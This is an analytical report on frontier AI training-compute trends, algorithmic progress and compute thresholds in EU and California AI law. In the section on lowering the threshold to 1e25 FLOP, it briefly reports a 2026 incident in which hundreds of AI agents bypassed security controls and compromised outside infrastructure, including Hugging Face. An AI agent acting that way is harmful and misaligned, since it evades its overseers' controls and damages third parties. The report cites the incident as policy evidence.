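In 2024 the largest known runs used around 5e25 FLOP. Six years of growth at 4x a year would bring that to 5e25 × 4⁶ ≈ 2e29 FLOP, which exceeds GPT-4's training compute by about as much as GPT-4's exceeded GPT-2's. Epoch AI examined four constraints to find out whether a run of that size would be possible by 2030. It assumed the run would last two to nine months and one company could gather 10–40% of the available power or chips.

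| Constraint | Supply by 2030 | Largest possible run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1–5 GW | 1e28–3e29 |
| Power across several sites | 2–45 GW | 2e28–2e30 |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100-equivalents for training | 1e29–5e30 |
| Data | 400 trillion–20 quadrillion tokens | 6e28–2e32 |
| Latency | – | 3e30–1e32 |

Epoch AI estimated the power requirement by scaling up from Llama 3.1 405B. A run of 2e29 FLOP would use 5,000 times as much computation, but Epoch AI expected chips to become 4 times as energy-efficient, 8-bit arithmetic to double the efficiency again, and runs to last 3 times as long. With these changes, the run would need about 200 times as much power, or 6 gigawatts.

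On the supply side, it forecast that the capacity of American data centres would grow from 40 to 90 gigawatts by 2030. Other uses would take 60 gigawatts, leaving 30 for AI. If the leading company had a third of that and devoted 80% of its share to one run, the run would have 8 gigawatts, which would be just enough.

The chip estimate depends on advanced packaging, which joins the processor to its memory, and on production of the fast memory itself, both of which are hard to expand. Epoch AI expected output to grow by 30–100% a year. Its median estimate was that 100 million H100-equivalents would be available for training, enough for 9e29 FLOP.

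The range for data is the widest. The public web holds about 500 trillion tokens of text, over 30 times as many as the largest known training sets of 2024. At 20 tokens per parameter, using all of it once would support a run of about 8e28 FLOP. Images and video might triple the supply, but nobody knew how much they would help with language and reasoning. Epoch AI left out synthetic data, which could extend the supply further but would require a lot of compute.

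Epoch AI concluded that a run of 2e29 FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030, with power as the tightest constraint and chips next. Companies would have to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on the cluster, and Epoch AI did not try to settle whether they would.

### What has changed since 2024

The chip supply has grown about as expected. If chip output grows 30–100% a year and chips get 1.44x as fast each year, the computing power sold should grow 1.9–2.9x a year. The measured rate since 2024 is 2.5x. A 90-day run of 2e29 FLOP at 40% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic would need about 65 million H100-equivalents. If the world's stock grows 2.5x a year from 20 million at the end of 2025, it will reach 780 million by the end of 2029, and the run would use 8% of it. If growth slows to 1.5x a year after 2027, the run would use 23%.

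The leading companies are also acquiring power sooner than the study expected. Its central figure for the leading company in 2030 is 10 gigawatts, a third of 30 gigawatts. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that OpenAI's internal forecast is for "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027.

Two of the study's other assumptions now look too generous. It assumed that training runs would become three times longer, but they have not become longer, and without that increase a run of 2e29 FLOP would need about 17 gigawatts instead of 6. It also assumed that one run could use 80% of a company's capacity, but Epoch AI's *Power demands of frontier AI training* later put the split at roughly equal parts for training, experiments and serving users. With a third of its capacity for training, the leading company in the 2030 projection would have about 3 gigawatts instead of 8. Competition from users may increase,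 since Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page reports that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply them.

Data may run short earlier too. For a fixed supply of tokens, the largest run is inversely proportional to the number of tokens per parameter, because using more tokens for each parameter means training a smaller model. Llama 3.1 405B used about twice as many tokens per parameter as Epoch AI assumed, and DeepSeek-V3 used 20 times as many per active parameter. At DeepSeek-V3's ratio, the range for data falls to between 3e27 and 1e31 FLOP. Developers often choose high ratios because smaller models are cheaper to serve, so they could bring the ratios partway back down if data ran short.

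A run of 2e29 FLOP still seems physically possible by 2030, but it would take a larger share of one company's resources than the leading developers now give to training. The required growth rate has also risen. If no training run has used more compute than Grok 4's, reaching 2e29 FLOP by the end of 2030 would take growth of 4.5x a year from December 2026.

### Money and construction time

Cottier and colleagues found that the cost of frontier runs grows 2.4x a year. If that continues, a single run will cost roughly $60 billion at the end of 2030, up from about $500 million for Grok 4. The hardware formula gives a similar figure. At $2 per H100-hour and 40% utilisation, 2e29 FLOP would cost $280 billion, or between $50 billion and $75 billion after five years if computing power per dollar improves 1.3–1.4x a year.

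Few investors would commit such sums without evidence that the previous investment had paid off. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (2025) argues that they will therefore expand in stages, perhaps tenfold at a time, and that each stage takes longer than the one before.

| Investment in compute | Main task | Lead time (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Renting chips | about 0 |
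| $30 million to $1 billion | Buying chips | 0.5 |
| $3 billion | Building a data centre | 1–2 |
| $10–30 billion | Building a very large data centre or power plant | 2–3 |
| $30 billion | Upgrading a chip factory | 2 |
| $300 billion | Building a new chip factory | 4–5 |

Epoch AI's rule of thumb is that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year of lead time. OpenAI's stock of compute was worth over $15 billion in 2025 and growing 2.2x a year. On that trend it would reach a trillion dollars around 2030, or about 2035 with longer lead times. This forecast covers a company's total compute, and Epoch AI thought training runs could keep growing 5x a year for another year or two if developers gave them a larger share. Lead times can also shrink under pressure, as when xAI built the first stage of Colossus in 122 days.

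So far, spending has sped up rather than slowed. OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. This doesn't refute the argument, which applies most strongly at larger scales.

The world's chip supply sets a firmer limit. OpenAI and Anthropic used perhaps 15–20% of the AI computing power in operation at the end of 2025. In Epoch AI's illustration, they start at 20% and quadruple their compute each year while the world's stock triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% in five. After that, they can't grow faster than chip production. Sustaining 4x annual growth would require the whole industry to more than double its investment every year, from about $1 trillion in 2027 to over $4 trillion in 2029. Epoch AI considers this feasible only if AI is dramatically speeding up economic growth by then.

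### Forecasts for the largest run

Small differences in the assumed growth rate lead to very different figures for 2030. The table starts from Grok 4's estimated 5e26 FLOP in July 2025, except where noted.

| Assumption | Largest run in mid-2030 (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Growth of 5x a year | 1.6e30 |
| Growth of 4x a year | 5e29 |
| Training time fixed, hardware growing 3.2x a year | 1.7e29 |
| Training time fixed, hardware growing 2.7x a year | 7e28 |
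| No growth until December 2026, then 4x a year | 6e28 |
| Nesov's forecast for 2030 models, before his revision | 1e29 |

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* extrapolates current trends to 2030 and argues that training compute, investment, data, hardware and energy can all keep growing exponentially until then. The most credible reasons it gives for a break in these trends are a change in investor sentiment, tight regulation, shortages of chips or energy, and a change in how companies develop AI, such as automating much of the research.

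Vladimir Nesov expects growth in training compute to slow after 2028. His 2026 forecast assumed that a leading developer pre-trains its largest model for three months in 8-bit arithmetic, using between a quarter and a third of its computing capacity. This gave 1.3e27 FLOP for 2026, 2e28 for 2028 and 2.2e29 for 2031. Growth falls from 3.9x a year before 2028 to 2.2x a year afterwards, when he bases each company's capacity on a forecast of world capacity. He also expects a shortage of data. If 200 trillion unique tokens are available, as he assumes, a developer in 2031 would have to train on its data about four times and use a model four times as large as would otherwise be efficient.

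Even with the bend, Nesov's forecast reached 2e29 FLOP only a year after Epoch AI's date. He lowered the start of the curve after Anthropic's disclosure. He had previously expected a frontier model of 2027 to take 6e27 FLOP in 8-bit arithmetic. In his reply to backslashN, he expected Anthropic's next large pre-training run, which the company has postponed until January 2027, to take about 1.5e27 FLOP in 16-bit. He did not revise the later years in that reply, but if they all fell by the same factor, the 2031 figure would be about 5.5e28 FLOP.

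### How earlier forecasts of a slowdown fared

In 2022 CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, expected growth in computing power to slow. It recommended relying more on efficient hardware and algorithms and on methods for particular applications. Its example was AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, which had not needed record amounts of compute. Growth did stay far below the 11.5x a year that OpenAI had measured in 2018, but scale remained central to the leading developers' strategy. GPT-4 (2023) used about 60 times as much compute as GPT-3, and Grok 4 (2025) used about 25 times as much as GPT-4.

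Nesov's earlier article *Slowdown After 2028* predicted that training compute would grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029, so that matching the progress of the six years after ChatGPT would take 20 to 25 years. If compute grows 4x a year before the slowdown, it would grow about 1.4–1.6x a year afterwards, little more than better chips provide at a constant budget. It is too early to test this prediction. His later forecast of 2.2x a year is less pessimistic.

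Growth in the largest training runs may already have slowed, for reasons these forecasts did not emphasise. No known run since July 2025 has used more computing power than Grok 4, although developers had enough chips for a larger one. A 90-day run of 5e26 FLOP needs about 160,000 H100s at 40% utilisation, and OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million at the end of 2025. Unless someone has kept a larger run secret, developers chose to use their additional chips for experiments, reinforcement learning and serving customers. If so, limits on power and chips are a poor guide to the size of the next few runs.

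### From compute to capability

Whether slower growth in compute would also slow progress in AI depends on how much of that progress comes from better algorithms, and on whether improving those algorithms requires more compute.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, derived one such link. Their measure of capability is METR's time horizon, the length of software task, in human working time, that an AI system completes with 50% reliability. It doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2025. They assumed that the time horizon depends on training compute C multiplied by an algorithmic factor A, so that doubling A has the same effect as doubling C. Better algorithms come from experiments, so A grows at a rate that depends on E, the compute for experiments:

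dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

A positive β means that each further proportional improvement is harder to find. Under this equation, steady growth in E eventually produces steady growth in A, in a fixed ratio. If training and experiments both grow in step with the company's total research compute, the growth of the time horizon is proportional to the growth of that total:

future horizon growth = future compute growth × (past horizon growth / past compute growth)

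Growth rates here are logarithmic, so if compute growth slows from 4x a year to 2x, its rate halves, and the time horizon doubles every 14 months instead of every seven.

To test the idea, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, where the algorithms stayed nearly the same. The logarithm of the time horizon rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute. A single slope for both families explained 91% of the variation within them, or 95% after an adjustment for inefficient ratios of data to parameters. The trend flattened somewhat for the largest models, and the researchers did not consider two families decisive evidence.

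They then used OpenAI's own spending forecast, in which growth in compute slows from about 2028. Under that forecast, systems that complete month-long tasks with 50% reliability arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. If returns to compute diminish, as the flattening suggests, even systems that complete week-long tasks with 50% reliability arrive seven years late instead of two. Adding human researchers to the equation makes little difference, since halving compute growth then lowers time-horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

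Whitfill and colleagues' most doubtful assumption is that compute alone limits algorithmic progress. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that AI systems that automate research might greatly speed up progress without extra hardware. Whitfill and colleagues assume this won't happen, so their projected delays apply only if it doesn't.

Recent progress has also departed from the fixed ratio. The article *METR Time Horizons* notes that companies achieved the faster growth of 2024–2025 without raising compute any faster than before. Epoch AI found a similar break in its Capabilities Index. Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the best score has risen 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. A new training method can evidently change the ratio of progress to compute, at least for a while.

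### How fast algorithms improve

Researchers measure algorithmic progress by how much less training compute a developer needs each year to reach the same capability. Estimates vary widely. Ho and colleagues found about 3x a year in a 2024 study of pre-training from 2012 to 2023.

Whitfill and colleagues' model implies that algorithms improved about 3.5x a year. A doubling time of seven months means the time horizon grows 3.3x a year. In their data, the horizon grows with compute to the power 0.45, so the product of compute and algorithms must have grown about 14x a year. Training compute accounts for roughly 3.9x of this, which leaves 3.5x for algorithms, with a 95% interval of 1.9x to 37x.

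Epoch AI used its *Capabilities Index* to estimate software progress at about 6x a year. The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by Ho and colleagues, which puts models on a common scale even if they were tested on different benchmarks. Epoch AI then compared the scores with estimates of training compute and attributed the improvement that compute did not explain to software. If outsiders have increasingly overestimated the compute of new models, they have overestimated its growth and underestimated the contribution of software. Correcting an overestimate that had grown to a factor of three over five years would raise the 6x to about 7.5x.

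MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives the highest estimate, 16–60x a year for models from 2023 to 2025. It tracks the models that reached each level of capability with the least compute so far. A commenter on LessWrong objected that the result depends mainly on Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, whose developers are widely thought to have made up for inefficient methods with extra compute. Later models matched them with much less compute, which reflects the inefficiency of those two models more than progress at the leading edge.

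Kaplan's statement that algorithmic progress has dominated recent gains fits the sixfold estimate. If algorithms improve 6x a year and training compute grows 4.5x, algorithms account for 54% of the combined logarithmic growth. At 3x a year, they would account for only 42%. Their share is higher at a company whose training compute has grown more slowly, as Anthropic's may have. McCandlish similarly said that more efficient methods let models reach higher capability with the same compute or less, according to a Taiwanese news report, 自由時報's *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026). Both men know Anthropic's internal figures but have not published the breakdown.

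Progress would probably slow if compute stopped growing, because finding better algorithms takes compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which the speed of software progress depends on research labour to the power 0.55 and research compute to the power 0.45. In this model, doubling research compute alone would speed up progress by 37%. METR had attributed 80% of the past year's acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI itself. Tadepalli argues that AI's share falls below half after accounting for the extra compute that the company had reason to add as its researchers became more productive.

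Some algorithmic improvements also help only in large runs. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* credits the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, with a 10–50x gain in efficiency at large scale, while some other innovations made no difference to training efficiency. If runs stopped growing, developers would lose the extra benefit that methods like the transformer gain with scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, thinks this dependence on scale matters little for measurements inside companies, because developers probably reassess their algorithms every few months and the size of their runs changes little in that time. It matters more for estimates that compare models many years apart, because part of the apparent algorithmic progress would not have appeared without larger runs.

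## What the trend means for compute thresholds and verification

Laws in the European Union and California use training compute to decide which AI models need extra oversight. A fixed threshold is most useful while the most capable models are also the largest and only a few companies can afford to train them. More models exceed the threshold each year as compute gets cheaper and training runs grow, while better algorithms let developers train very capable models without reaching it. These changes also affect proposed international limits on AI, because inspectors would have to find the chips.

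### Why regulators chose compute

A regulator wants to identify a risky model before its release, and preferably before training begins. Testing what a model can do requires a finished model, and nobody knows how many people will use it until it is on the market. Training compute can be estimated much earlier, since a developer has to plan a large run in advance. *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) lists this as one of several practical advantages. Compute also costs little to calculate, and the company that supplies the chips can check how much a developer used without learning how the model works. Because large runs are expensive, a threshold spares small developers.

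Compute must also give regulators some indication of risk. A model's errors in predicting text fall steadily as training compute grows, a pattern known as a scaling law. Models that predict text better tend to be more capable. More capable models can do more damage if misused, and more people come to rely on them. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024), a legal article, makes the same argument but allows for occasional surprising leaps in performance.

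Heim and Koessler call compute a crude proxy for risk and recommend it only as a first filter. Developers above the threshold would have to notify the regulator and test their models, and the results would help determine which safeguards the models need. The researcher Sara Hooker questioned in 2024 whether compute tracks risk at all, and warned that thresholds might soon become obsolete. Heim and Koessler replied that she had overlooked the limited role that thresholds should play. That answers part of her objection, since a false alarm mostly means some extra paperwork and testing for a developer, but the filter would still miss a dangerous model trained with compute below the threshold.

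### The rules in force

Two thresholds mattered most in early December 2026.

| Law | Threshold (FLOP) | Compute that counts | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 1e25 | Training before release, including fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data | Notify the European Commission, test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model |
| California's SB 53 | 1e26 | The original run and the developer's later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes | Publish transparency reports; with revenue above $500 million, also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk |

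The EU presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 1e25 FLOP poses systemic risk. The provider can try to rebut this presumption, and the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. In its guidelines, the Commission also uses 1e23 FLOP to help decide whether a model counts as general-purpose.

According to the California Department of Technology, SB 53 defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 1e26 operations. A large frontier developer also had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year, including its affiliates. A California Assembly analysis says large developers must publish their procedures for managing catastrophic risk and a report on each model they release, while smaller frontier developers publish only a high-level report. The law does not set safety standards. The National Law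 Review summarises the law's definition of a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage.

The two laws can give different totals for the same model. Suppose a developer uses 8e25 FLOP on pre-training, 1.5e25 on reinforcement learning and 1e25 on generating synthetic data. The EU's method gives 1.05e26. SB 53's definition doesn't mention synthetic data, and without it the total is 9.5e25, just under California's threshold.

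Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count only pre-training compute. Fine-tuning usually added only about 1% to the total, and developers often repeat it many times on one model, so it is hard to track. This advice was reasonable in 2024 but is now outdated. xAI used about as much compute for Grok 4's reinforcement learning as for its pre-training, so counting pre-training alone would omit about half the model's total.

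Other American rules are less settled. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report models trained with more than 1e26 operations, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. New York and Illinois have enacted their own laws on frontier AI, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). A draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, would override state laws on AI model development for three years. Nobody had formally introduced it by 9 December, when Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) appeared.

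California may also change its threshold. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions. It has to consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. Compute does well on the first two criteria but poorly on the third, because outsiders' estimates for undisclosed models can be wrong by a factor of ten, as large as the gap between California's threshold and Europe's. Verification would require records from the developer or its chip supplier.

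### The thresholds in chips

At 40% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic, one H100 performs about 3.1e21 FLOP in 90 days:

9.89e14 FLOP/s × 0.4 × 7.78e6 seconds ≈ 3.1e21 FLOP

Dividing each threshold by this figure gives the number of H100s needed to reach that threshold in a 90-day run. The table repeats the calculation for older and newer chips.

| Chip | Peak 16-bit speed (teraFLOP/s) | Chips for 1e25 FLOP | Chips for 1e26 FLOP |
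|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 125 | 25,700 | 257,000 |
| A100 | 312 | 10,300 | 103,000 |
| H100 | 989 | 3,250 | 32,500 |
| Blackwell, at 2.5 times an H100 | about 2,500 | 1,300 | 13,000 |

A training run at the EU's threshold would have needed two and a half times as many V100s as there were chips in the supercomputer that Microsoft built for OpenAI around 2020. With Blackwell chips, the same run needs an eighth as many chips as that supercomputer had. If speed per chip keeps growing 1.41x a year, the number of chips needed to reach a fixed threshold will halve every two years.

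Lower precision further reduces the number of chips needed to reach a threshold, since neither law adjusts for the number format. Nvidia's Rubin chips are 4.4 times as fast in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit, while older chips are usually twice as fast, according to Vladimir Nesov's reply to backslashN. A developer training on Rubin in 8-bit could therefore reach a threshold with less than a quarter of the chips it would need in 16-bit, if utilisation stayed the same.

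A training run at either threshold uses a tiny fraction of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI estimates the total supply at around 20 million H100-equivalents, enough for about 600 simultaneous runs of 1e26 FLOP or 6,000 of 1e25 FLOP.

The thresholds also exempt fewer developers as prices fall. At $2 per H100-hour, a run of 1e26 FLOP costs about $140 million and a run of 1e25 about $14 million. If computing power per dollar improves 1.4x a year, these costs will fall to $26 million and $2.6 million in five years. Many start-ups will then be able to afford runs that only the richest companies could afford when legislators set the thresholds.

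### More models above the line

How quickly models accumulate above a fixed compute threshold depends on the size of the largest training runs and on how many other developers train models of nearly that size. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects both. It first estimates the compute of each year's largest run from investment in the cluster, computing power per dollar and training time. It then assumes that other models will be distributed below the largest one much as they were between 2010 and 2024, adjusting for how many come close to it. Finally, it draws a random sample of models from this distribution and counts those above the threshold.

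Suppose 40% of notable models have historically used at least a hundredth as much compute as the largest run of their year. If the largest run in some future year takes 1e28 FLOP and developers release 100 notable models that year, about 40 of them would use at least 1e26 FLOP.

Epoch AI ran the calculation for three scenarios.

| | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest cluster in 2030 | $30 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |
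| Notable models released in 2030 | 68 | 162 | 310 |
| Models with over a tenth of the largest run's compute, 2030 | 3 | 11 | 56 |
| Total above 1e26 FLOP by 2027 | about 10 | about 30 | about 80 |
| Total above 1e26 FLOP by 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

Even in the conservative scenario, where investment stalls, the total grows sixfold in three years. As frontier models use more compute, a fixed threshold covers more of the ordinary models below the frontier.

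A regulator could have more models to oversee than these figures suggest. Epoch AI counts only notable models with their own training run, so DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek built from V3, count as one model, though a law might treat them as two. The count also omits many models far below the frontier because they are not notable enough. In May 2025, at least 324 models were probably above 1e23 FLOP, but only 156 of them were notable.

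Kumar and Manning made a separate forecast in 2025, also from Epoch AI's database. They modelled how each year's releases would be distributed over training compute and counted the models above each threshold. By the end of 2028, they expected 103 to 306 models above 1e25 FLOP and 45 to 148 above 1e26, with 90% confidence. The two forecasts agree fairly well. If Epoch AI's median total grows at a steady rate from 30 to 235 over three years, it will be about 120 at the end of 2028. But their agreement is weak confirmation because both forecasts extrapolate from the same data.

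So far, fewer models seem to have passed 1e26 FLOP than Epoch AI projected. Its median scenario had 10 such models by 2026, but its list, which runs to September 2025, has estimates above 1e26 for only Grok 3, GPT-4.5 and Grok 4. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models were also below 1e26. The projection assumed that the largest run would keep growing 4.6x a year, but no known run has exceeded Grok 4's since July 2025. Unless developers have kept many large runs secret, the projection of 30 models by the start of 2027 looks too high. The growing number of models above the threshold is a more immediate problem at 1e25 FLOP, which GPT-4 had already passed in 2023.

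### Capable models below the line

Better algorithms cause the opposite problem. If they cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of six each year, matching a model that takes 1e26 FLOP to train today will take 1e25 FLOP 15 months from now. At a factor of three, that drop will take 25 months. To keep covering the same capability, a regulator would have to lower the threshold tenfold every one to two years.

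Heim and Koessler foresaw this but also gave reasons to raise a threshold over time. Models just above it may turn out to pose little risk, and as training gets cheaper, the rules apply to companies less able to afford compliance. They didn't think it was obvious whether the threshold should go up or down.

In a 2025 article written with contributors from Google DeepMind, Epoch AI argued that periodically updating compute thresholds would not be enough, because the training process itself is changing and nobody knows how much capability each new kind of computation adds. If developers were only getting better at pre-training, regulators could lower the threshold to match. The article describes three problems with adding pre-training and post-training compute together.

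Some training operations contribute far more to a model's abilities than others. OpenAI's o1 probably started from GPT-4o and added less than 10% to its pre-training compute. Scores rose from 48% to 77% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, and from 50% to 95% on a set of hard mathematics problems. Spending the same extra compute on more pre-training would have changed almost nothing. Part of the gain came from letting the model reason for longer when answering, which uses no training compute. OpenAI has not confirmed which model o1 started from or how much compute it took, so the 10% is a guess, but it would have to be many times higher to alter the argument.

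The usual total also leaves out some of the compute that developers use. In distillation, a small model learns to imitate a larger one, and the small model's total doesn't include the larger model's training. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the performance of Google's BERT with 3% of its training compute. Microsoft's phi-4 learned partly from text written by GPT-4o, and generating synthetic data took compute equal to about a quarter of the model's pre-training budget. Developers also train separate reward models to grade answers during reinforcement learning. The EU counts the compute used to generate synthetic data, but not the compute used to train a larger model for distillation.

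The remaining issue is that a finished model becomes more capable when a developer connects it to tools, even though its training compute stays the same. Anthropic's Claude Code gives a Claude model access to a programmer's files and software, and OpenAI's o3 does much better on tests with tools than without them.

Epoch AI didn't conclude that compute thresholds are useless. A regulator only needs to identify the models that deserve a closer look, and Epoch AI expected the most capable ones to keep coming from developers with the largest compute budgets. Anthropic's disclosure supports this only if "budget" means the company's total compute. Anthropic is one of the world's largest users of AI chips, but some of its models that advanced the frontier in 2026 took less than 1e26 FLOP each to train.

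### Whether to lower the line to 1e25

Anthropic supported SB 53 and called its threshold of 1e26 FLOP a starting point. Since June 2026 it has recommended 1e25 for large developers. IT之家 reports that Sam McCandlish argued in his 4 December statement that a threshold of 1e26 alone could miss some highly capable models. He also wanted regulators to consider what models can do and how much AI speeds up research, as well as the size of individual runs.

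Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an earlier model, illustrates his point about the threshold. Anthropic told Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, that it was not a 1e26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, according to a note that Willison (2025) quotes on his blog. At $2 per H100-hour and 40% utilisation, $20–40 million pays for 1.4e25 to 2.8e25 FLOP. One of the best models of early 2025 was therefore probably above Europe's threshold and well below California's. Anthropic added that future models would be much bigger, but most of those it released in 2026 did not reach 1e26 FLOP.

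McCandlish's other example was a 2026 incident in which hundreds of AI agents bypassed security controls and compromised outside infrastructure, including that of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. He said the law didn't cover the incident because of the 1e26 threshold. Pho (2026) confirms in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover the hack, which involved OpenAI's systems, and reports that state senator Scott Wiener considers the narrower law a mistake. If McCandlish is right, OpenAI's models were below 1e26 FLOP, but he acknowledged that Anthropic can't see other developers' training data. The damage may also have been too small for a law about catastrophes. The incident shows a gap in SB 53, but a lower threshold might not have closed it.

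David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, opposes a threshold of 1e25 FLOP. In October 2026 he criticised a draft federal bill from Anthropic that used this figure, predicting that the bill "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). He criticised the threshold again on 30 November, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for federal legislation on testing, auditing and the pace of AI development in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Sacks argued that rich companies could absorb the cost of compliance more easily than small ones, and that the threshold was about 100 times below the roughly 1e27 FLOP of leading models (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026).

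The record doesn't support 1e27 as a typical figure for leading models.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of 1e25 |
|---|---|---|
| Sacks's figure for leading models | about 1e27 | 100 |
| Grok 4, the largest known run (estimate) | 5e26 | 50 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Nesov's guess) | 3e26 | 30 |
| GPT-5 (estimate) | 5e25 | 5 |
| Most Claude models of 2026 (disclosed) | under 1e26 | under 10 |

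Sacks's figure of 1e27 FLOP is twice the estimate for the largest known training run, and no developer has disclosed a run that large. The figure may fit the largest runs of 2027, since Nesov expects Anthropic's next big pre-training run to take about 1.5e27 FLOP. For most of Anthropic's 2026 models, it is at least ten times too high. A threshold of 1e25 FLOP is therefore much closer to today's leading models than Sacks suggested.

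Sacks's worry about small firms doesn't depend on that figure and is more convincing. The final run for a 1e25 model costs about $14 million. If final runs take 10–23% of spending on research compute, as Denain and Wu found, the developer spends roughly $60–140 million on research compute. A well-funded start-up can afford that now, and costs are falling. Without another condition, a threshold of 1e25 would eventually cover many companies far from the frontier, as Sacks predicted.

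A revenue condition like SB 53's would remove most of this problem, and Anthropic's recommendation is limited to large developers. But such a condition would exempt a small company that trained a dangerous model. The California Legislature wrote in the findings of *California SB 53* (2025) that smaller companies' models may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that more legislation may then be needed.

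A training compute threshold of 1e25 FLOP would miss some strong models, such as DeepSeek-V3, which took 3.3e24 FLOP to train. No single threshold can cover every capable model and also exempt every small developer.

### Other ways to draw the line

Regulators could set the threshold relative to the largest run so far. Kumar and Manning considered a rule that covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest, and expected it to capture 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028. This would keep regulators' workload steady, but a developer could not be sure in advance whether the rule applied, because that would depend on compute figures its competitors keep secret. If Grok 4 took 5e26 FLOP, the threshold would now be 5e25, which is also the best estimate for GPT-5, so a twofold error in either estimate could decide whether the rule covered GPT-5. The threshold would also rise with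 the largest run, so it would stop covering new models as capable as those regulators had considered risky a year or two earlier.

Spending is harder to reduce through better algorithms, because companies tend to reinvest what they save. *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes a California bill, introduced on 8 December 2026, that combines a spending threshold with a compute threshold. It would apply to developers that spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research and development in the past year and have trained at least one model with more than 1e25 FLOP. From April 2027, it would limit the share of their compute that they may use for such research, including training, experiments and running AI agents. They also couldn't use a frontier model to automate their research for a period after each change to that model. Lifland and colleagues support the bill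 and have advised one of its sponsors.

The spending condition addresses Sacks's objection, because a start-up with a $14 million training run would be far below $1 billion. Anthropic would qualify, since it spent several billion dollars on research compute in the first half of 2026. Unlike a threshold for single runs, a rule for the whole company also covers the experiments that produce better algorithms. The main difficulty is that a company would have to separate frontier research from its other work in its accounts.

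Some proposals combine many criteria. The *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, a proposed ballot initiative, lists company valuation, capital raised, research spending, revenue and staff numbers alongside training compute of 1e26 FLOP, which a commission could adjust. It has a separate requirement based on what the company's AI systems can do. Using more criteria makes it less likely that an important developer is left out, but harder for a company to tell whether it is covered.

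Capability tests are the most direct measure of what regulators care about. Heim and Koessler wanted them used to decide which safeguards a model needs, but not which models to examine, because tests are costly and come late. By the time a developer has finished a huge run, any risks the tests reveal already exist, including the risk that the model will be stolen.

Pre-training loss is a measure somewhere between compute and capability tests. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI has proposed that developers agree on limits based partly on loss and cross each one only when they can monitor their models well enough. A METR researcher quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thinks loss is a much better guide than compute alone because it reflects better algorithms as well as more compute. Kaplan values loss as a research tool but argues that a limit based on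 it would be easy to game and would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which loss doesn't measure. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 support the last point, since they have nearly the same loss but very different capability scores.

In November 2026, California's government recommended that the state set baseline safety standards for all AI companies, with independent testing throughout training and release (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). If the legislature agrees, a compute threshold would matter less for deciding which companies have any duties, though it could still determine which have the heaviest. In *Trust but Verify*, a guide to implementing laws like SB 53, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) treat the choice of which companies to cover as one of the early decisions that will shape how the state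 manages risk for years.

### Verifying an international limit

Governments can rely on domestic developers to report their compute, and can punish those who lie. Countries that distrust one another need a way to check each other's reports. High chip counts make this easier because large clusters are expensive and use a lot of power. The table shows what a 90-day run on H100s requires, assuming 1,700 watts and $35,000 per chip, including other equipment.

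| Training compute (FLOP) | H100s | Power (megawatts) | Hardware cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1e24 | 325 | 0.6 | $11 million |
| 1e25 | 3,250 | 6 | $110 million |
| 1e26 | 32,500 | 55 | $1.1 billion |
| 5e26 (Grok 4, estimated) | 163,000 | 280 | $5.7 billion |

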